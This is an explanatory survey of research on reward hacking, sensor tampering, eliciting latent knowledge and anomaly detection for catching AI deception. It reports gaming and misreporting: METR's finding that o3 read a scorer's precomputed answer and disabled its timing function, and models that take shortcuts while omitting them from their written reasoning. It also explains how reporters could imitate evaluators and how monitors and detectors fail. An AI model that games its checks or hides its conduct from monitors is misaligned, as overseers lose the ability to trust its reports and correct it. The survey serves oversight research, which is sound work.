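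In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what would happen next in a video game where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. They then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions. In one version, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever throwing a fireball. Sometimes a fireball began to form, and the agent's movements made it disappear. The same movements did not stop the monsters in the actual game from throwing fireballs.

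Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the simulator's predictions were, with a setting called the temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the simulator but did no better in the real game than a player that moved at random, which scored about 210. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the simulator's mistakes harder to rely on, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the agent learned less.

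By 2025, learned simulators were good enough to teach much longer tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes an agent that was trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft and then practised only in a simulator learned from those recordings. In the real game, it mined diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, though in fewer than 1% of its attempts. The training kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the recorded players. This limits how much the agent can exploit the simulator's errors, since a simulator is most reliable in situations that its training data cover.

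Acting in the real environment can correct a learned simulator's mistakes. The agent that survived for 2,086 steps in simulation soon died in the real game, and anyone watching could see the failure. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested adding recordings of such attempts to the training data and repeating the process. But this works only if the score in the real environment is trustworthy. If the robot's sensor always reports a 1 in the shower, spending more time there only confirms the robot's forecasts.

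### Reward hacking in language models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports how often language models exploit a real scoring system. On a set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's most capable models, exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 runs, or less than 1%. METR thought part of the difference might be that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

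In one task, the model had to make a program run faster. Its solution searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled a function that the scoring program needed to time it properly. This was a very literal form of sensor tampering, and it required an accurate understanding of how the scoring worked. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they answered that users would not want them. Several generations of models have since replaced o3, so these rates don't measure how often current models do the same.

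## If a model knows the facts, can training make it report them?

A model that cheats a scoring program has to work out how the program measures success, and a planner that doctors a camera feed depends on a predictor that represents the doctoring. Overseers could prevent both if they could ask the model what was happening and get answers that matched what it represents. Christiano and colleagues call training a model to give such answers *eliciting latent knowledge*. This is difficult because overseers can reward only answers they can judge, and the answers they most need are about events they can't judge.

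### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To train the vault's reporter, the overseers need questions with known answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI system run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People label the recordings, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

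The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will do the same with hard ones. To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables influence which others. The two networks contain different variables. Training could then produce either of these reporters:

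- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, it might answer that the diamond is in the room whenever the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal.
- The evaluation simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that answer.

People draw the right conclusions about the training recordings, so both reporters answer every training question correctly. They differ once a strong planner covers the lens with a perfect photograph. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the evaluation simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabelled even one recording, training would favour the simulator, because only the simulator would reproduce their mistake.

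Better labels help up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. Someone running the vault exploits weakness 9 and then labels the recording, knowing what they did. An observer who thinks only of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 would notice nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer in training. But a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all 100, still gets every answer right in training. It will fail only when a planner exploits some fact about transistors that nobody knows.

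Christiano and colleagues test proposals by looking for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which training would produce the wrong reporter. A method with a counterexample therefore isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

### Held-out sensors

The overseers could install a second set of sensors, keep its readings from the model, and show them to the people who label the recordings. If a hidden microphone picks up a thief's footsteps while the camera shows an undisturbed room, those people will label the diamond as stolen. A reporter that imitates somebody who saw only the camera images will then be wrong.

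Training can then produce a reporter that imitates somebody who had both the camera and the microphone. This reporter predicts what the microphone would pick up, then works out what a person would conclude from that and the camera images. This may take little extra computation, since the predictor may have to represent the thief's movements anyway. The reporter doesn't need to know exactly where the microphone is, because it can guess well from where people have put microphones before. A planner that relies on this reporter has to fool the microphone too, but if it succeeds, the overseers get the same false reassurance.

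Keeping the second set of sensors secret can delay the problem. If their readings never enter the training data, the model can't learn about those particular sensors from it, and the overseers can use them to check whether their method works. But each time the overseers revise the system in response to the hidden readings, they select a little for systems that look good on those sensors too. Researchers face the same problem when they reuse a set of test questions too often.

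A more ambitious proposal is to train the model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor. The overseers could then ask what an X-ray machine in the corner would have shown. However, every training example comes from an installed sensor, so if the model represents that there is no X-ray machine, nothing in its training determines how it should answer. Even a sensible answer may be useless, because a planner that searches the vault for sensors and tampers with all of them would have tampered with the X-ray machine too. The correct prediction would then be the doctored reading.

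### Rewarding varied answers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, ran a contest for new ideas and received 197 entries. *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. One family of proposals starts from two situations with identical pictures, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and doctored the feed. An evaluation simulator gives the same answer in both, but a direct translator doesn't. Overseers might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary even when the pictures stay the same.

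Suppose certain pictures leave a careful person 90% sure that the diamond is there, and this confidence is well calibrated. A simulator that always gives the person's best guess will answer yes every time, while a direct translator will answer no 10% of the time. But a reporter could also answer no in a random 10% of cases, using the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness, because those numbers differ between situations even when the pictures don't. Its answers would then vary as much as the translator's and depend on the predictor's state, but they would be unrelated to whether the diamond is there.

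Many contestants tried to repair this by rewarding answers only if they were useful to a second model, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from them. This discourages random answers, but a reporter can still encode information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to versions that blocked simple codes by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. It still thought a reporter could encode information in its answers about details that the observations leave open, such as whether anyone has tampered with the sensors.

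Another idea was to train many reporters and keep those that agree. But if training tends to produce evaluation simulators, most of the reporters will imitate the same people, so they will agree even when those people are wrong.

### Penalising complexity

An evaluation simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole video. A direct translator needs only a rule for converting each concept. Overseers could take advantage of this difference by training the reporter to minimise

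error on the labelled questions + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, training will prefer the simpler one.

Christiano and colleagues object that the translator may not be the simpler one. Its complexity grows with the distance between the predictor's variables and human concepts, while the simulator's depends only on how people reason. For illustration, suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million parameters. If the predictor has variables for solid objects, a rule for counting the people in a room might take a thousand. If it has variables only for atoms, the rule might take ten million, and the penalty would select the simulator. So the penalty is least dependable where the ontology mismatch is greatest.

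Penalising computation time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason about the video separately. However, this extra reasoning takes little time if the training questions are easy. The overseers could also penalise reporters that rely on the finished video, since the predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute the final images.

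But a reporter can sometimes determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although he may not yet have decided to take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible can then report that the diamond is safe before determining whether he takes it.

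### When is an honest answer a true one?

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem mathematically, using their distinction between truthful answers, which match the facts, and honest ones, which match the system's own model. They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he always follows them, his calls are honest, but about one in a hundred is false. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. When he overrules them, his call is honest but false, because his model of the situation is wrong.

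In the main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about temperature. The reports don't mention sunshine. The system may be able to infer it, because sunshine affects the temperature, but the developers can't check its answers about sunshine. In the formal model, the reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe.

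Their most encouraging theorem concerns questions that the system's observations settle completely. For these questions, a sufficiently capable system's honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof builds on Richens and Everitt's result that agents which adapt well to changes must have learned an accurate causal model:

1. Let δ be the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible expected score. The errors in its causal model are at most proportional to δ.
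2. The same is then true of its answers. Given its observations, the probability it assigns to each possible answer is within Cδ of the correct one, for some constant C.
3. If the observations settle the question, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ.
4. Once Cδ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess.

Rewarding truth then also rewards honesty. If an infallible evaluator checks every answer, this holds even when the observations don't settle the question, because the agent earns the most on average by giving its best guess. In football, the evaluator might be a perfect video review of every call.

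### Evaluators that make mistakes

Real evaluators can make mistakes. In the second main example, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to predict whether code is correct. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's label and 0 if it doesn't.

Friedl and colleagues call the engineer's mistakes learnable if, for some question, the agent can tell that the engineer's most probable verdict differs from the most probable true answer. Suppose the engineer usually overlooks a certain kind of bug. A piece of code has a 95% chance of containing it, and there is a 90% chance that the engineer will approve the code. The honest answer, "incorrect", earns an average reward of 0.1, while "correct" earns 0.9. An agent that maximises its reward therefore answers "correct", even though its own model gives the code only a 5% chance of being correct.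 More generally, by the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, *every* agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator.

Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of the code, the honest answer to a clear case still earns an average reward of 0.9. As in majority-vote training, systematic errors do more damage than the same number of random ones.

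Another theorem covers evaluators that make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, perhaps on code that somebody has written to deceive them. The proof compares two goals:

1. One goal is to give the true answer. The other is to give the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the two goals favour the same answers to every training question.
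3. Consider an agent that has an accurate model of the world and always pursues the goal of matching the evaluator. It performs perfectly in training.
4. On the deceptive code, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although its model favours the right one.
5. If the training may produce any agent that performs perfectly, it may produce this one.

More labels of the same kind can't solve the problem, because the two goals lead to the same answer on all of them. Labels help only if they cover situations where the evaluator would otherwise be wrong, so someone has to find out the truth about those situations another way.

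Economists know how to design rules that reward honesty. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object. A deployed language model usually gets no reward for its answers, so overseers need training that keeps it honest without one.

### What it means for training to be indifferent

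The last step of the proof depends on a condition that Friedl and colleagues call indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A strategy that continues until the agent reaches a certain skill level isn't indifferent between skilled and unskilled agents, but it may be indifferent between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator of equal skill.

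Given this condition, the conclusion follows immediately, since training that could produce any capable agent could produce a dishonest one. The more informative part of the theorem is that a capable but dishonest agent always exists, however good the labels are. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce such an agent. It would hold even if training produced an honest agent every time, as long as the developers couldn't know that it would.

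Friedl and colleagues also claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, which doesn't quite follow from their result. Two agents can behave identically in training while one has a simpler internal structure, and the usual training methods tend to find simple solutions first. If honest reporting were reliably simpler, these methods would favour it even with feedback only on behaviour. The counterexample to the complexity penalty is a reason to doubt that honesty is always simpler, but experiments are needed to show how often it is simpler in practice.

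The theorem also doesn't rule out training that examines the agent's internal calculations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. It doesn't apply either if the evaluator is right in every possible situation. Developers can sometimes get closer to that with better instruments, as astronomers did when a telescope let them observe Neptune directly.

Several other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in reality. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and every question clearly refers to one of those variables. The agent is never mistaken about its own observations. Even the fallible evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it lacks information. Dishonesty is still possible under these assumptions, so dropping them is unlikely to remove the problem. It could also make the problem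 harder to state, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about something the agent's model has no variable for.

The theorems about capable agents also require the conditions of Richens and Everitt's result. The theorem about evaluators that make no mistakes in training doesn't depend on that result, because it needs only one dishonest agent that performs perfectly.

### Demanding consistency among explicit statements

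*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that never learns to please an evaluator. People wrote most training text, so a model that learns to continue it learns to imitate them. The proposal is to rewrite the data before training, so that a sentence in an article, such as "the drug works", becomes a record that this author wrote on this date that the drug works. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs enter the data as plain statements of fact.

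The predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given all of these data. Its explanation of why the author wrote the sentence has to include the plain statement "the drug works" as one possible cause, alongside others, such as the author having misread a trial or owning shares in the manufacturer. Whether the drug works is a latent variable, because nobody has observed it, but the statement is in ordinary English, so the overseers can ask for its probability. They can separately ask what people would say about the drug, and the design is meant to prevent the predictor from confusing the two questions.

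A second component suggests statements that bear on the answer, and the predictor gives each a probability. In the vault, these must satisfy

P(diamond) = P(diamond | tampering) · P(tampering) + P(diamond | no tampering) · P(no tampering).

Suppose the predictor gives tampering a probability of 0.6, and gives the diamond a probability of 0.1 of being there with tampering and 0.95 without it. The probability that the diamond is there is then 0.06 + 0.38 = 0.44. An answer of 0.9 would violate the equation, and training penalises such violations. To make 0.9 consistent without changing the conditional probabilities, the predictor would have to lower the probability of tampering to about 0.06. This new value would also have to fit its probabilities for the thief's movements, the state of the recorder and so on. Like the colluding witnesses in Queloz's example, a predictor that gives one false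 answer needs other false answers to support it, and one of these may conflict with something the overseers can check.

Consistency alone can't tie the statements to the facts. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters whose answers didn't fit together across different situations, but their counterexample was a reporter that learns to look consistent. An ideally careful observer's beliefs would also obey the equation, so all the probabilities could still be consistent if "the diamond is in the vault" came to mean "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". Alice's opinions could meet the consistency requirement in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues for the same reason.

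Bengio and colleagues also rely on two things to settle what the statements mean. First, the data include measurements and proofs as plain facts. If the same wording matches the facts wherever somebody has measured them, they expect it to keep its meaning where nobody has. Second, one fact can explain many observations. If a drug works, that helps explain hospital records, articles and sales, so a predictor that looks for compact explanations should favour facts over a separate explanation for each remark. They present both expectations as premises that need testing. They list requirements for rewriting the data but don't give a procedure for it.

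The measured cases help most when people's claims turn out to be false. If a guard writes that the diamond is safe and an inspection finds the pedestal empty, the predictor can learn that the truth differs from what guards write. But it can't learn from this case that the truth may differ from what a good inspector would conclude, because here the two agree. Friedl and colleagues found this same ambiguity between true answers and an evaluator's answers. The wording of the measurements also matters. If the vault's camera faces a photograph of a diamond, "the camera recorded an image of a diamond" is true, but recording that measurement as "the diamond is in the vault" would add a falsehood to the facts that everything else is supposed to rely on.

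Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a predictor could have internal representations that no statement expresses. They argue that it can be safe anyway, because the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

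An evaluation simulator is a difficult case for this argument. It will overlook the same dangers that people overlook, so its errors are coordinated even without a goal of coordinating them. If training favoured such a predictor because it was simple, C could be large even though nobody rewarded the predictor for causing harm.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed it is by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. The researchers hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the description and apply this to a better evaluator than any in training. They cite earlier experiments in which strong models, trained on labels from weaker ones, corrected some of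 the mistakes in those labels. This is evidence that training sometimes favors the truth over the evaluator's opinion.

In one experiment, a Llama model with eight billion parameters was trained on political texts, each written by another model from one of four standpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each text came with a description that named its standpoint. In testing, the description specified an unbiased text, although none of the training texts were unbiased. A third model judged whether the Llama model responded equally well to requests from opposite political sides.

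In the other experiment, a Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing. The description conveyed the value of *s*, which measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the researchers tested the model with a description that set it to 0. In both experiments, they also trained some models without descriptions and others with descriptions shuffled among the examples.

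| | Before training | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political responses | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Correct judgements of sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| Wrongly agreed with the user | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

Correct descriptions improved results on both tasks and shuffled ones didn't, so the improvement came from what the descriptions meant. On the political task, the descriptions limited the damage from biased examples, but the model was still less even-handed than it had been before any of this training. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as indicating only the direction of the effect.

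The addition task is a less demanding test of honesty than it may seem, because the model already got more reward for correcting the user whenever *s* was below 1, which was half of the range in training. Without a description, the model couldn't distinguish these cases from the ones where agreeing got more reward. The descriptions let it distinguish them, and the final test extended a pattern that was already present. Even so, only six of the nine training runs learned the pattern, and the other three kept agreeing with users.

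The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its contest, which was to number evaluators by how careful they are, train the model on the first few, and then give it a much higher number. It worried that the model would learn what data to expect for each number and behave badly when given one that no real evaluator could have. A description of a perfect evaluator might have the same effect. Harris and colleagues tested their method only where the ideal answer was easy to recognise, as with a sum. On a question that no evaluator could judge, the model might still give the answer that an unusually careful person would believe.

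### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read it for signs of cheating, and they could penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking one and leaving it out of the written reasoning. The second way, it could still earn whatever reward the shortcut brought. As with the engineer who overlooks a certain kind of bug, the feedback depends on what the evaluator notices. An overseer who counted shortcuts only by reading the reasoning could then conclude that the model had improved greatly when it was taking as many as before. To find the unmentioned shortcuts, the overseer would need other evidence of what the model had done.

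## Can a false reading be recognised by how it was produced?

An overseer who can't rely on what a model writes could look instead at how it reaches its predictions. A camera records the same picture whether it faces the diamond or a perfect photograph of it, but the model may predict that picture in two different ways. It may predict that the diamond stays on its pedestal and calculate how light will reflect from it, or predict that somebody hangs up a photograph and calculate how that will look.

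Even a genuine picture is good evidence about the diamond only if the diamond helped to cause it. One way to check what caused a reading is to look for the other effects that cause should have had. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) treats measurement errors and real changes as different interventions on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose a boiler's thermometer and pressure gauge both depend on the water's temperature. If both readings jump, the water has probably got hotter, but if only the thermometer's does, that reading is probably wrong.

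This check requires a reliable graph. The vault's owners don't have one for a powerful planner's plans, but the predictor's internal calculations might contain an equivalent.

### The usual reason for the picture

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a way to use those calculations without translating them into human terms. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of trusted cases, in which the overseers are confident that whenever the cameras show the diamond, it is there. The method has three steps:

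1. Find an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a picture of the diamond in the trusted cases.
2. When the predictor forecasts such a picture for a new plan, check whether the same explanation covers it.
3. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing. How strange a plan looks does not always show whether it leads to the picture in the usual way.

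ARC imagines a predictor that simulates physics. The usual explanation of why a diamond keeps appearing on video is that light reflects from atoms whose arrangement hardly changes from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because somebody made an object that looks like the diamond. Even a copy that matched the diamond atom for atom would not fit the usual explanation. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but the swap is a huge disturbance, and somebody arranged for the result to match.

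### What would count as an explanation?

The explanation has to show how the predictor's parameters produce its forecasts. Saying that the predictor forecasts diamonds because training made it match reality is true, but it explains forecasts of a photograph just as well. Nobody expects to prove from a large network's parameters that its simulated objects stay where they are, so ARC wants something weaker than a proof, a heuristic argument that gives a best estimate and can be revised when someone points out what it missed.

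The default assumption in such arguments is that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose the predictor forecasts a diamond on the first camera in 90% of trusted cases, and on the second camera in 90% too. If the forecasts were unrelated, it would forecast a diamond on both cameras in 81% of cases. If it does so in 90%, explaining the extra nine percentage points requires finding the part of the calculation that influences both forecasts.

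ARC can do something like this for simple networks. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, an ARC researcher speaking for himself, describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its parameters. It tracks statistical summaries of the activations from layer to layer, and for typical networks with random parameters it is more efficient than running the network on sample inputs. But training adds structure that random parameters lack, and Winer writes that ARC has no complete account of how to describe that structure and use it in the estimates, even for one non-trivial example.

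### Rare tampering and new defences

ARC's method allows for some tampering in the trusted data. Even if none occurred, the predictor may give tampering a small probability, so a full explanation of its forecasts will include tampering. Suppose that in the trusted cases, 96% of the predictor's forecasts of a diamond arise because nobody tries to steal it, 3.9% because the lock defeats a thief, and 0.1% because of tampering. The overseers don't know which of these reasons are bad, only that bad reasons account for less than some fraction ε of the forecasts, say 0.2%.

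The rule flags a new forecast if some set of reasons explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted forecasts but does not explain the new one. The set without tampering explains 99.9% of the trusted forecasts, above the required 99.8%, so the rule flags a forecast that depends on tampering. The set without the lock explains only 96.1%, so it does not qualify, and forecasts that depend on the lock pass.

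The method can miss tampering or flag an honest plan. If tampering caused 1% of the trusted forecasts, every sufficiently complete set would include it, so the method would accept it as normal. If an honest defence accounted for only 0.05% of them, the method would flag it. Raising ε catches more tampering but also flags more honest plans.

A completely new defence contributed to none of the trusted forecasts. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, the method may flag a clever way of stopping a thief as readily as a doctored camera.

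ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases they agree because both depend on the diamond. A new defence changes why the diamond is safe, but not how the diamond affects the sensors. Tampering changes the readings without acting through the diamond. The overseers should therefore find the point where the causes of the two readings usually meet, and check whether the new forecast still depends on it. ARC set this idea aside until it has a definite account of what an explanation is.

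### Criticisms of the programme

Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw the line between tampering and harmless novelty. In his *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, but the AI's own swarm shoots them down and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe and the cameras are working, but it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed "for the usual reason". Matolcsi expects false alarms over much smaller changes, such as a thief with a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. He says the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has an algorithm to test, or even knows what one would look like.

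The level of description also matters. A system that protects the diamond only to serve some other aim of its own might one day steal it to serve that same aim. An explanation broad enough to cover new drills might then cover the theft as well.

Matolcsi also discusses a proposal that treats contradictory camera pictures as a warning sign of tampering. The pictures from a complete plan can agree even if the plan doctors the cameras, so overseers could ask the predictor what the cameras would show if some of the plan's actions were removed. If the plan is honest, the thief may then succeed, but all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. If the plan doctors two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

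Matolcsi thinks the idea may be useful but sees several problems. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion incomplete versions, although a good search might not need to try them all. A greater problem is that an honest plan can look like tampering. If a thief is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI protects them, removing half of the AI's actions would leave some cameras unprotected, so the pictures would contradict one another. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. He also doubts that any training set can be both varied enough to represent normal behaviour and free of misbehaviour.

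ARC recommended his posts to its readers. Winer partly answers them by pointing out that they predate much of ARC's current research, which focuses on estimating how often a model will behave catastrophically. But he largely agrees with the posts about anomaly detection, which he calls optional and "mostly on the back burner". He says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

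Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, is more hopeful about explanations in general. He writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that all computational phenomena very probably have good explanations. He gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. He still thinks explanations could help overseers reward the causes of good readings instead of the readings themselves.

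### The tampering benchmarks

Experimenters can test whether simpler detectors separate real successes from faked ones without waiting for a theory of explanation. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets for this purpose in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has several measurements, plus a true answer that the detector never sees in training. The measurements always match the truth in the *trusted* data, but in the *untrusted* data they sometimes all look good when the truth is bad. The researchers call such an example a fake positive.

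| Dataset | What the overseers want to know | Measurements | Trusted share of training data | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a "diamond" still in a list after a short program has run? | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | 20% | 8% |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story really reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | 11% | 13% |
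| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that an edited version should then have | 25% | 2% |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description asks? | Five to ten tests | 10% | 4.5% |

For example, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so every measurement is good even though the program is wrong. The trusted programs in this dataset have at most four lines, and the researchers removed short programs that were wrong but passed some of the tests.

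Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to turn it into a detector. One baseline trained a model only on the trusted data and hoped that it would learn to recognise real success. Another used the model's own confidence that the measurements would be good. The researchers compared these with four other techniques:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** learns from untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, since something must have interfered with at least one of them. The probe then looks for similar signs where all the measurements agree.
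- **Dirtiness probing** learns to tell trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted data, in the hope that the fake ones look least like the trusted ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the information about whether all the measurements are good from the model's activations. It then trains a probe on the trusted data, hoping that the probe will find the truth instead.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning** leaves some of the untrusted data out of part of the training, so that the model has less reason to connect tampering with good measurements.

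The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers also trained a detector on the true answers to estimate the best achievable score. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be good, and then the detection results.

| Dataset | Predicting good measurements | Telling real successes from fake ones |
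|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | All four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but far from perfectly |
| Text properties | 0.75 | The same technique did best, but well below the achievable score |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently, once as close to the best achievable score and once as not close. In the story experiments, some detectors trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the others, which means they tended to rate fake successes above real ones.

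The success of probing for evidence shows that disagreement among measurements in some cases can help detect tampering in others, where the measurements agree. But the method depends on tampering sometimes failing and leaving clear traces. The text and programming datasets have no such traces, which the researchers consider a serious lack of realism. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is still more likely to work than training strong models on labels from weaker ones in general.

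### Later detectors

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, also used trusted data, but looked more directly for unusual processing. They trained models to answer correctly when the question contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They then trained detectors on correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, and tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on the hardest quarter, with new names.

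The best detector that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.85 on a Mistral model and 0.76 on a Llama model. Access to the unlabelled test questions raised these to 0.94 and 0.79. Performance varied widely between tasks. On the Llama model, the detectors averaged 0.93 for addition but only 0.49 for questions about city populations, although the model had learned to use the faulty rule on those questions. On the Mistral model, they averaged 0.91 for the same population questions.

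Different detectors usually succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Scores correlated at 0.97 in one pair of detectors that used activations and at 0.99 in another, so agreement within either pair would give overseers little extra evidence.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had much better results on a different problem. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters w and records how much each change affects the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits a given output. The score of a new input x is the average, over trusted examples zᵢ, of

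Corr[loss(zᵢ; w), loss(x, the model's own answer; w)].

If the model answers x by the same process it uses for the trusted examples, the same changes should tend to disturb both, and the correlation will be high. A low correlation suggests that the model used a different process for x.

In one test, the model gave a hostile answer whenever a biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. This method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on activations had 0.76. Across all the language-model tests, its AUROC was between 0.98 and 1. Accuracy fell only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the same trigger rose to 5%. The method needs more computation than the alternatives, and it requires trusted examples in which both the model's processing and its answers were normal.

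A backdoor is a special rule inside the model, but a predictor may not need a special rule to forecast a doctored picture. If it simulates physics, it can use the same laws for light from a photograph as for light from a diamond. Small changes to its parameters might then disturb both forecasts in similar ways. Success at detecting backdoors therefore gives only limited reason to expect success at detecting tampering.

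Detectors can also work from a system's behaviour instead of its internal calculations. METR (2025) prompted language models to monitor a collection of agents' runs, and the best monitors scored 0.96 and 0.91 in two detection tests. Such a monitor can help with actions it can interpret, but ARC's proposal is for plans that nobody can follow.

### How many alarms would be real?

The number of false alarms depends on the threshold overseers choose as well as on the detector's AUROC. Keenan and colleagues suggest a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted cases. If the scores of honest and tampering plans follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 will catch about 90% of tampering at that threshold, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 will catch about 43%.

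Suppose the better detector examines 100,000 plans that all lead to good pictures, and 100 of them involve tampering. It flags 90 of these, but it also flags 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 plans without tampering. Fewer than one in fifty flagged plans therefore involves tampering. The detector is still useful if the overseers can reject every flagged plan, because tampering among the remaining plans falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

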